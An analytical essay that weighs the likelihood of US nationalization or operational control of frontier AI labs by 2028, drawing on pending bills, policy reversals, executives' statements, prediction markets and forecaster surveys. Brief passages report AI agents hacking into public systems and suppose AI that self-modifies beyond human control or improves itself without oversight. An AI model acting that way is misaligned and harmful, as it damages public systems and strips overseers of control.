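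### What the bills in Congress say

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), proposed by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing program at the Department of Energy. The program would develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The word "nationalization" appears nowhere else in the bill. Congress would have to pass another law before officials could use this program to take over a lab.

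Supporters and critics have both drawn attention to the phrase. MIRI, a research institute that worries about losing control of superintelligence, welcomes it in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* as a sign that the senators take the danger seriously. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) says the program would have to recommend measures that include potential nationalization. The bill requires less than that, because officials could list nationalization as an option and advise against it.

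The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than most people would. A system would qualify if it could work independently for long periods, match or exceed humans at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Since it would not have to be far more capable than people, officials might have to prepare their options when AI reached roughly the level of AGI.

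Other parts of the bill would give the government more immediate power. A developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to provide the model's code, training data or weights if the energy secretary asked for them. The developer could not release the model without taking part in the program, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. That minimum is only about 0.5% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but the duty to hand over weights would be a major change because it would give the government a working copy of the model. The bill does not authorize the military to use that copy.

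The bill would require a company to take part in testing and provide information, but would not require its model to pass the tests. The company would also remain free to use the model internally, and Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion to begin with internal use. Reason reports that Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", which overstates what the text would allow.

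The bill has been in the Senate since September 2025. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing AI agents that had hacked into public systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against stifling innovation and indicated that the House would not act on AI before the November elections. Between the start of summer and mid-September, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

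Another bill, in the House, would put AI testing under the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. It proposes an evaluation program, not a project to build AGI. AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) lists one cosponsor.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals that would give the government more control. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

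| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organizations | Require approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government staff inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases, limit the growth of capabilities |

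The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced in July with Republican Jay Obernolte, would have required audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A revised version a few months later would also let the government block a model, but Obernolte has not signed on to it.

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to a takeover. Government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. Officials could limit how fast a lab's models improved or restrict the computing power and other resources it used to develop them. They could also require enough human oversight to prevent fully automated AI research. These powers would amount to operational control because officials could overrule a lab's managers on both training and release.

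Under the proposals, the government would not own the labs or lead their work. Officials could stop a company from building something, but they could not order it to build a weapon or share its methods with a rival. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, that would fulfill a forecast of growing state control, but not Aschenbrenner's more specific forecast of a merged government-led project. The law might make such a project less likely, because officials worried about safety would already have a way to intervene.

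Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, so Congress would have to pass it by the end of June 2027 for those parts to apply by the end of 2028. Only the power to order an emergency halt would be available almost immediately. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto the act. It has only one Republican sponsor and would need far more Republican support to become law.

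### How quickly could policy reverse?

Trump has already changed direction on AI several times. He abolished Biden's reporting rules in January 2025 but created a voluntary review of frontier models less than a year and a half later. Ten days after that, his administration used export controls to restrict Fable 5. The accord came about two weeks after his "hoax" remark. His support for the industry in 2025 therefore does not mean he will leave it alone in 2028.

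These reversals mainly affected who decides whether companies may release a model, and officials could make them by signing a document or sending a letter. No comparable reversal has changed who builds the models or who pays for them. A government project would probably need large appropriations, secure sites, thousands of skilled people and a president who wanted it. The policy record is therefore stronger evidence against a government project by 2028 than against operational control.

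The strength of this evidence depends on how early preparations for a project would become visible. Suppose a forecaster initially saw a 20% chance of a government project by the end of 2028. The forecaster also believed there was a 40% chance that officials would publicly ask Congress for money to build AGI by December 2026 if a project were coming, and a 5% chance if it were not. Without such a request, the forecaster's probability of a project would fall to about 14%. Aschenbrenner expects the government to act late, so he might put the chance of an early request at only 15% even if a project were coming, in which case the probability would fall only to about 18%. Secret planning would weaken the evidence further, although Congress could hardly hide a program costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

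A crisis could make Congress act faster. Solender points out that after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol, Congress passed $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending and a $280 billion semiconductor and research bill with votes from both parties. But neither law put an industry under government control. The semiconductor law subsidized chipmakers and left their managers in charge, much as the 2024 commission proposed to pay companies to work on AGI. So even in a crisis, Congress might fund the labs without taking them over.

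The Super Intelligence Force's 120-day period ends in February 2027, the same month the president is due to send Congress his budget for the fiscal year that begins in October 2027. If neither the force's work nor the budget includes plans for a state-led AGI project, the next regular budget request will come in early 2028, leaving less than a year to start one within Aschenbrenner's window. Congress could still provide emergency money at any time.

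## What AI leaders and prediction markets expect

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, expects much more government intervention than the policy record suggests. At an Andreessen Horowitz summit in March 2026, he said that Silicon Valley could not claim AI would take everyone's white-collar job, refuse to help the military, and still avoid having its technology nationalized. Wilkins reports in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* that Elon Musk, whose company xAI had just agreed to work on classified military systems, replied "Good point" on social media.

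Karp went further in early June, when he told the technology talk show TBPN that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the frontier labs, according to Lichtenberg. He had spent six months calling other executives to warn them that "we're going to be nationalized".

Karp's reasoning is mostly about voters, whereas Aschenbrenner's is about military power. Karp complained that companies credit AI for layoffs that happened because a competitor was beating them, and said they might as well sign up for Bernie Sanders's manifesto. Public anger over layoffs could lead to a tax or a public shareholding as easily as to a secret AGI project. Karp gave no date, so nobody can score his prediction. He made it partly to change how executives behave, and if they took his advice, the takeover might never happen. His company, Palantir, would also benefit, because it supplies the military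 with other companies' models.

### Altman's two answers

Sam Altman was more doubtful. He took questions on X at the end of February, just after OpenAI had announced its Pentagon agreement and the government had banned Anthropic. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, he said nationalization "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", although he sensed the threat of it behind many of the questions. He also said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project".

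One user asked Katherine Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would force it to give the Pentagon an AGI. She said no, because "We control which models we deploy". Her answer covers only what OpenAI had agreed to, and that same week the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic with a law that might override such an agreement.

Altman had an interest in both of his answers. He needed huge sums from investors, so he had reason not to tell them he expected to lose the company. His company had also recently become a Pentagon supplier, so he had reason to praise government projects. Casey Newton, who co-hosts the podcast Hard Fork, thought Altman did not want nationalization, at least not yet, and hoped that an agreement other labs could also sign would take pressure off the industry. His co-host, Kevin Roose, worried that the Anthropic dispute was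 an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization.

Altman's later offer of a 5% stake is also ambiguous. Patterson and Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* includes gaining goodwill and winning contracts among his possible motives. If either is correct, he presumably takes political pressure seriously, but that does not mean he expects a seizure.

### What other leaders have said

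Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has described the most explicit plan for government control. In December 2024 he said on Bari Weiss's podcast that Biden administration officials had told him the government would completely control AI through two or three large companies, and that he should not bother funding start-ups. If his account is accurate, some officials thought much as Aschenbrenner expected. But Andreessen funds start-ups and had backed Trump, and the officials he described left office in January 2025.

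Other leaders have predicted or proposed something milder. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the lab Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that governments and the public would want to act as AI became more visibly powerful. Such action could mean regulation rather than nationalization. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, advocated an AGI research collaboration modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He was recommending an international project rather than predicting an American one.

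Anthropic has asked for more government oversight without predicting nationalization. Lichtenberg reports that the company warned in June that its systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight, and that it joined OpenAI in asking Congress for more safeguards. Its later prospectus lists political risks, but these are weak evidence of what Dario Amodei or his colleagues expect, because companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and don't say how likely each one is.

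President Trump's intentions matter more than any executive's, but he has not committed to a position. He told TIME that the US might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, saying, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### Betting on a government stake

In early August 2026, prices in a thinly traded market on the exchange Kalshi implied a probability of about 17% that the federal government would take a stake of at least 1% in both OpenAI and Anthropic before 2027. The implied probability was about 34% before 2028 and 49% before 20 January 2029, when Trump's term ends. A Kalshi contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 17 cents implies a probability of about 17%.

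If 2026 ends without a deal, the longer-term probabilities should fall. In August, prices implied an 83% chance of no deal in 2026 and a 32% chance of a deal after 2026 but before Trump's term ends. Ruling out 2026 and changing nothing else would lower the chance of a deal by the end of his term from 49% to about 39% (0.32/0.83).

These prices are hard to reconcile with earlier ones on Polymarket. Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in* shows that in mid-July, traders there put the chance of a federal stake by the end of 2026 at 16% for OpenAI and 20% for Anthropic. Stakes in both companies would include a stake in OpenAI, so Kalshi's 17% chance of both should not be higher than Polymarket's 16% for OpenAI. Together, the prices imply no chance of a deal with only OpenAI, although OpenAI had offered shares and Anthropic had not even discussed a stake with the White House, according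 to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). News in late July might have changed traders' minds. But they had traded only about $1,000 on each company at Polymarket, so perhaps nobody had compared the two sites.

A minority stake would also give the government very little control. One percent of Anthropic's ordinary shares, for example, carries only about 0.5% of the votes. Robinhood's *Which companies will the US take a stake in this year* would pay out even if the government acquired only certain rights to convert other assets into shares. The government could also gain control without a stake. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization and what it means for AI* (2026) describes the Defense Production Act as a source of "control without equity". A bet that the government will take a stake could therefore pay out without a takeover,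 or lose because the government took over by other means.

### Betting on control

Other markets ask about control directly. Octagon AI, a site that analyzes prediction markets, describes a Kalshi contract that pays out if the US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030. Users of Manifold bet play money on similar questions, with quite different definitions:

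- Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* requires the power to override the company's board and executives on core business decisions or on developing and deploying models. That is operational control.
- Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* also counts credible reports that officials consistently pressure the chief executive into major decisions that serve government objectives. It does not count ordinary contracts.
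- Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* counts either ownership or control, and its deadline matches the end of Aschenbrenner's window.
- Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* distinguishes "hard" nationalization, which means majority ownership or comprehensive control, from a "soft" version. Permanent government liaisons with broad oversight, plus federal licenses for large training runs, would count as soft nationalization, so the SAFE AI Act might qualify by itself.

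The table also includes a Manifold market on whether a "top US AI lab" will be nationalized. CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* lists the market's price but not its resolution criteria.

| Outcome | Deadline | Date of price | Probability | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of any private AI company or project (Kalshi) | End of 2029 | June 2026 | 40% | 419 contracts |
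| Control of OpenAI or its major technologies | End of 2029 | Early 2026 | 21% | 88 traders |
| Control of Anthropic | End of 2027 | April 2026 | 14% | 4 traders |
| Ownership or control of a major lab | End of 2028 | September 2025 | 23% | 9 traders |
| Hard nationalization of any frontier company | 1 January 2030 | September 2025 | 47% | 9 traders |
| Soft nationalization of any frontier company | 1 January 2030 | September 2025 | 78% | 9 traders |
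| Nationalization of a top US lab | End of 2030 | June 2026 | 65% | 39 traders |

The different definitions explain only some of the variation. In September 2025, one group of nine traders gave a 23% chance of ownership or control by the end of 2028, while another gave 47% for a stricter outcome with a deadline only a year later. The second market covers more companies, including little-known ones that have spent over $10 million on computing to train a large model. Its traders put the chance of hard nationalization at 39% for some company other than the four best-known labs, but only 21% for OpenAI. Even so, the gap between the two markets is probably mostly noise because the groups are so small.

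None of these markets is about the single state-led project that Aschenbrenner predicted. Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* excludes the version he thought most likely, because it does not count a lab as nationalized if its relationship with the government merely resembles a military contractor's. A trader who agreed with him that the labs would end up like Boeing should therefore bet against nationalization in that market.

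If the monthly chance of a takeover is constant from June 2026, Kalshi's 40% chance by the end of 2029 implies about a 31% chance by his deadline, the end of 2028. But Kalshi's contract covers any AI company, and control of one small company would not give the government control of AGI development.

### Why small markets are unreliable

A market price is informative when people who know better can profit by correcting it, but they can earn very little on the Kalshi contract. Suppose someone is sure that the true probability of a takeover is 20%, not 40%. A contract that pays $1 if there is no takeover costs 62 cents, so their expected profit is 18 cents, a return of about 29%, or 7.5% a year until 2030, before fees. Even on 419 contracts, the total ever traded in this market, the expected profit would be only $75, and few people would do much research for that amount.

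Prices in such a market can also move for no good reason. The Kalshi price fell by nine percentage points on 16 April 2026 and rose by nine two days later, and Octagon AI found no news to explain either change. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* was much more active, with $319,365 bet by early November. Traders gave about a two-thirds chance to a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, and Anthropic ended its first day of trading at about $1.75 trillion. Those bets show that traders expected a successful share offering, but not that they had ruled out a later government takeover.

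The Manifold prices are also not fully independent evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast. Manifold's chart for the OpenAI market marks a 15-point rise when he published *Situational Awareness*. The essay reported no government decision to take over OpenAI, so if it caused the rise, traders were responding to his argument. Some of the probability they assign to a takeover may therefore come from his forecast.

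Changes in a market over time are somewhat more useful, because its definition usually stays the same. The probability that a top US lab would be nationalized rose from 42% in January 2025 to 65% in June 2026. The rise suggests that the events of early 2026 made a takeover seem more likely to the people who follow the question, but it doesn't make 65% a reliable estimate.

### What a panel of forecasters expected

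The 2025 workshop reported in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* is the best available survey because its participants answered precise questions and explained their reasons. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. The five policy experts averaged 40%, and the six professional forecasters averaged 28%. The participants were very unsure, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%.

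Workshop participants gave an average 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would be in charge if the government led the project. Multiplying this by their average probability of a government-led project gives about a 16% chance of a project run by the national security state, the scenario closest to Aschenbrenner's. In 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop transformative AI, lower than the workshop's figure for government projects in general.

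The workshop's 34% estimate and its 4% estimate for nationalization both exclude takeovers after training is complete. But three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it, once officials realized its strategic importance.

The participants gave their estimates before the Pentagon banned Anthropic and the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, which might have led them to expect more government control. But forecasters can overestimate how quickly informal pressure will turn into binding rules, even rules that fall far short of a takeover. According to X-Risk Daily, the forecasting group Sentinel gave a 32% chance that the US would regulate the release of all new frontier models by 3 November 2026. On that date the government's general review of new models was still voluntary, though that outcome is unsurprising given a 32% forecast.

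Faster AI progress could also lower the estimate for a government project. Four participants thought the system might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could build it. By their reasoning, if AI speeds up research tenfold by 2028, the probability that a government-led project builds the system first is below 34%. Their reasoning doesn't rule out a government takeover soon afterward, when officials could see what a private company had built.

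## Rival forecasts of how states and labs will end up

The workshop's participants thought private development more likely than a government-led project. But private development could end in different ways, from labs that need official permission for every release to labs that no official can control. Several writers have described alternatives to The Project, some to predict what will happen and others to recommend an arrangement or plan for one.

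### Control that grows by steps

Convergence Analysis, which raised the objections from cost and politics in August 2024, calls its alternative soft nationalization. It expects the US government to combine whichever policy tools meet its security concerns at the time, and to take full control of the labs only as a last resort. Convergence lists thirteen groups of tools. Some would let officials monitor or manage a lab, or limit what it develops, whom it serves and how it uses computing power. Others cover staff, secrecy and security, and the last two are government shareholding and special taxes.

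Convergence illustrates low, medium and high government control with three invented scenarios. In the low-control scenario, the government acts after China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of American researchers in early 2027 with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. In the medium-control scenario, the US learns in late 2029 that China is developing swarms of AI-controlled drones, and draws its labs further into defense work. In the high-control scenario, set in 2035, a biotech start-up's AI makes it easy to design deadly viruses, so the government acquires the company and bans similar private research. Even then, it does not take over a frontier lab.

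The Cairo Review is more specific about the order in which government control would grow. In the first stage, visibility, labs report on their models, computing clusters and security. In the second, conditional permission, officials get access to training runs and a say over the release of model weights and dangerous capabilities. In the third, operational integration, labs develop classified models in secure facilities and the government directs some of their computing capacity. The article lists four triggers, including a dangerous new capability, any of which could push Washington to the third stage or beyond.

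Events have not followed this order. Claude entered classified networks in June 2024, which was an early form of operational integration. Seven months later, Trump revoked the main visibility rule, and the government did not restrict a release until 2026. The stages therefore look more like three kinds of control that can grow or shrink independently.

### Labs as defense contractors

In *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, Dubach uses Lockheed as his model. The company once built civilian aircraft, needed a government loan guarantee to survive in 1971, and now earns 92.5% of its revenue from government contracts. That shift took about 50 years, and Dubach expects AI labs to change faster.

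AI labs are far from depending on the government as Lockheed does. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, only slightly more than the company took in each day in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a quarter of Anthropic's revenue would be about $17 billion a year. If AI accounts for 1% of a defense budget of roughly $1 trillion, the Pentagon spends only about $10 billion a year on all AI. A lab is therefore very unlikely to become as dependent as Lockheed by 2028 unless military spending on AI soars or the lab's commercial sales collapse.

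A looser version is more plausible. The Cairo Review expects labs to stay private but acquire security clearances, classified work and a duty to give the government priority in a crisis. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that approved defense contractors stand between government agencies and the companies that make the models, so labs might not deal with the government directly. A lab could then resemble a supplier of aircraft engines more than Boeing, and officials would have less direct influence over it.

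A contractor industry might also have fewer labs. At a Pentagon dinner in 1993, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry warned executives to expect deep and lasting budget cuts, and within a couple of decades the number of large contractors had fallen from dozens to five, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Those companies consolidated because money was scarce, whereas investors are still investing heavily in AI. If investment fell, some frontier labs might merge or fail. But Chatham House (2026) suggests that a market correction could also shift attention to cheaper and open-source models, which would help smaller companies.

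### One project, with or without allies

The government could monopolize frontier training without taking ownership of the labs. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests in a footnote that it might use the Defense Production Act to reserve so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She takes no position on how likely a centralized project is, and acknowledges that people dispute whether this use of the act is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The clearest sign of such a plan would be an order telling cloud companies to refuse large training runs from anyone outside the project.

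*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls a US national project likely but too dangerous. The project it describes wouldn't have to merge the labs, because the government could back a single developer instead. According to the paper, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about half a percent of GDP a year at their peak. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is $150 billion a year. At that rate, the government would need more than five years to spend what Anthropic alone has committed to computing.

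In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) considers nationalization very unlikely, partly because private money is available. He argues that the government would rather include willing investors than replace them, and proposes a partnership of the US, its allies and the AI companies. Allies could share the cost and contribute researchers, electricity and parts of the chip supply chain. His model is the F-35 fighter program, in which allies' financial contributions affected what technology they received, which subcontracts they could bid for and how soon they got aircraft.

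Belfield ranks his proposal above private and national projects for safety and legitimacy, but last for feasibility. The partners would begin with a pilot, expand it gradually and later bring in the remaining projects, a process that could take years or decades. They might have a pilot at most by 2028. His argument for pooling money also depends on training becoming too expensive for almost any company, but so far the labs have kept finding investors.

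The research group Forethought recommends something similar, which it calls "Intelsat for AGI", after the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its paper *An international project to develop AGI* explains that even a short monopoly would give the developers time to slow down during an intelligence explosion. But another Forethought paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, tentatively opposes centralization because it would concentrate power. These are judgments about which arrangement would be best, so they are evidence about the future only if governments come to share them.

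### Labs that gain power over the state

The labs might instead stay private and become too powerful to control. One scenario in RAND's *AI and Geopolitics*, "U.S. Companies Lead the Way", is a mild version of this, in which the government continues to leave AI development to private companies. Aschenbrenner fears an extreme version, in which a chief executive could overthrow the government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first AGI project, whoever runs it, becomes a world government. It argues that this possibility makes a project run by several democracies, under explicitly temporary rules, more desirable.

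*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* finds no credible account of how a hands-off policy could last, because governments will get more involved as AI becomes strategically important. This is a good argument against permanent private control, but it is little help in predicting the situation in 2028. Governments could also get involved too late, or on terms that the companies set.

Companies can gain power by influencing officials as well as by defying them. Amazon's report about Fable 5 led the government to restrict another company's model, and The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers could become "quasi-regulators" of the labs they host. Chatham House warns that close ties between AI companies and the military could create a powerful "tech-military complex". If labs were gaining power over the state, officials would drop their demands more often when a lab refused, and the rules that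 labs prefer would become law.

### What each forecast implies for 2028

Few of these writers made dated predictions, so most of the entries below are inferences from the process each one describes.

| Forecast or scenario | Ownership | Who decides on releases | Security | Personnel | Frontier labs in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Project | Private or mixed | Government | Sealed government-run sites | A few hundred vetted researchers | One merged effort |
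| Soft nationalization | Mostly private | Labs, within federal limits | Federal minimum rules | Some limits on key staff | Several |
| Staged escalation | Private, perhaps with small state stakes | Labs and officials jointly for dangerous models | Secure sites for selected models | Clearances for some staff | Several |
| Defense contractors | Private | Government for military models, labs for the rest | Military standards for classified work | Separate cleared teams | Several, perhaps fewer than now |
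| Project that bars outside training | Private, but shut out of the frontier | Government | State-run | Project staff under government supervision | One |
| Allied partnership | Shared by companies and governments | Partners jointly | Strict at a pilot site | Researchers from several countries | Several, plus a pilot |
| Labs gain power over the state | Private | Labs | Each lab's choice | Each lab's choice | A few, perhaps with one far ahead |

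The number of labs is the easiest entry to check, but four of the seven rows allow several labs, and the last row could too. Those forecasts differ more clearly in release authority and personnel.

### What has happened so far

The events of 2024 to 2026 count most clearly against the forecast of a single project, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still compete and private investors still fund them. But these events fit every forecast with several private labs equally well.

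The 18-day restriction on Fable 5 is more informative. It fits the forecasts of soft nationalization and staged escalation, and would be surprising if labs were gaining power over the state. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also counts against growing lab power, because Anthropic lost its military business after refusing the Pentagon. The dispute fits poorly with the contractor forecast too, since Lockheed's position rests on a long and stable relationship with its main customer. Still, other labs were ready to replace Anthropic, so the industry could yet come to resemble Lockheed.

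The voluntary reviews and the September accord do little to show which forecast is right, because they could be early steps towards compulsory oversight or a way for companies to avoid it. A small government stake would not help either, because it would fit both soft nationalization and a plan to share AI's wealth that left the labs in charge. The NSA's proposed security clearances for code-breaking research would be better evidence of state control if they became compulsory.

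### Could soft nationalization be wrong?

Almost any new regulation seems to confirm the soft nationalization forecast, because it covers thirteen groups of tools. This gives it an advantage over its rivals but makes it less useful as a forecast. Suppose the chance of at least one new federal control on the labs is 99% if the forecast is right and 90% if it is wrong. Seeing such a control should then multiply the odds that the forecast is right by only 1.1.

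*The End of the Foundation Model Era* claims that governments have taken authority over every dual-use technology that materially changed state power, at least "in national security applications". A government nearly always decides how its own armed forces use a technology, so the claim is true even of computer chips, which private companies make. It therefore gives little reason to expect governments to control a lab's civilian products.

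The Cairo Review wrote in June 2026 that "Soft nationalization is already underway." A stricter test would let the forecast fail. It would pass on 31 December 2028 only if all three of these conditions held:

- Private shareholders still controlled at least two of the three American labs with the most capable models.
- The government was using at least three of Convergence's thirteen groups of tools to impose binding limits on those labs, and each limit had lasted at least 90 days. A limit is binding if a lab that ignored it would break the law or lose the ability to release its model.
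- No single government-led project did most of the country's frontier training.

The score on the second condition is probably zero in early December 2026. The accord and the reviews are voluntary, the restriction on Fable 5 was too short, and the clearances have only been proposed. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic limits what the government buys, not what the company may build or sell to others. The SAFE AI Act could supply several binding limits at once, but Congress would have to pass it by early April 2027 for them to count, because of its 18-month delay. The forecast would fail if, at the end of 2028, the government still relied on voluntary agreements or had merged the labs.

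A government request could count as binding if at least one lab refused it and officials then kept that lab's model off the market for 90 days. This test would miss some informal pressure, because a lab might comply with a request it could not safely refuse.

### China's version of the question

The Chinese government has less need to seize its AI companies because it already has much influence over them. It can require companies to register their models, and it can review their cybersecurity, allocate computing power and steer them into partnerships with state-owned firms. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that formal nationalization could drive away the researchers and entrepreneurs China needs. Beijing might consider harsher measures if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, an AI system caused a major incident, or a crisis broke out over Taiwan. It might also do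 so if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold first or Chinese labs moved their computing beyond its control. Even then, the article predicts that stricter licensing and compulsory government access would come before expropriation.

A government can influence AI companies without entering a national race to AGI. A commenter on a retrospective of Aschenbrenner's essay saw little evidence of such a race in China, and argued that Beijing had held its AI companies back by discouraging or delaying imports of Nvidia chips to help Huawei. If Beijing never announces a takeover, Washington will have no obvious Chinese project to respond to. But each government may mistake the other's partial control for a military program. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national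 security. American analysts often regard Chinese labs as effectively nationalized.

### How retrospectives have graded Aschenbrenner

Three retrospectives from 2026 differ on Aschenbrenner's government prediction, partly because its deadline has not passed. In March, Harris (2026) found in *How did Leopold do?* that the government's response was behind what Aschenbrenner predicted, but that there was still time for an AGI project. In June, the two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness* graded the project "Open". *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found most of his political program unfulfilled or reversed.

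Harris says that Claude did the evaluation's substantive analysis, with two rounds of criticism from Google's Gemini. The scorecard's author says that AI probably generated more than 30% of the text and that Claude helped substantially with the research. The scorecard also draws on Harris's evaluation, so the two are not independent.

The scorecard states in advance what evidence would change its verdict on four other predictions, but not on the government project. It mentions growing national-security involvement as relevant evidence, but that would also be expected under soft nationalization, staged escalation and the contractor model.

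*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* gives more informative evidence by checking a prediction that should come true before a takeover. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to tighten export controls as it recognized AI's importance. Instead, it scrapped a major rule on AI chip exports in May 2025, and that December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell more powerful chips to China if the government got 25% of the revenue. Officials who believed that AI would soon decide the balance of power would probably not have allowed those sales in exchange for a share of the revenue.

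The same retrospective suggests that Aschenbrenner's method works better for computing and electricity, which follow fairly steady trends, than for politics, where elections and coalitions matter. It lists several developments that could still improve his record, including the Genesis Mission growing into a consolidated national project and a change of administration, though the latter would come too late for his deadline.
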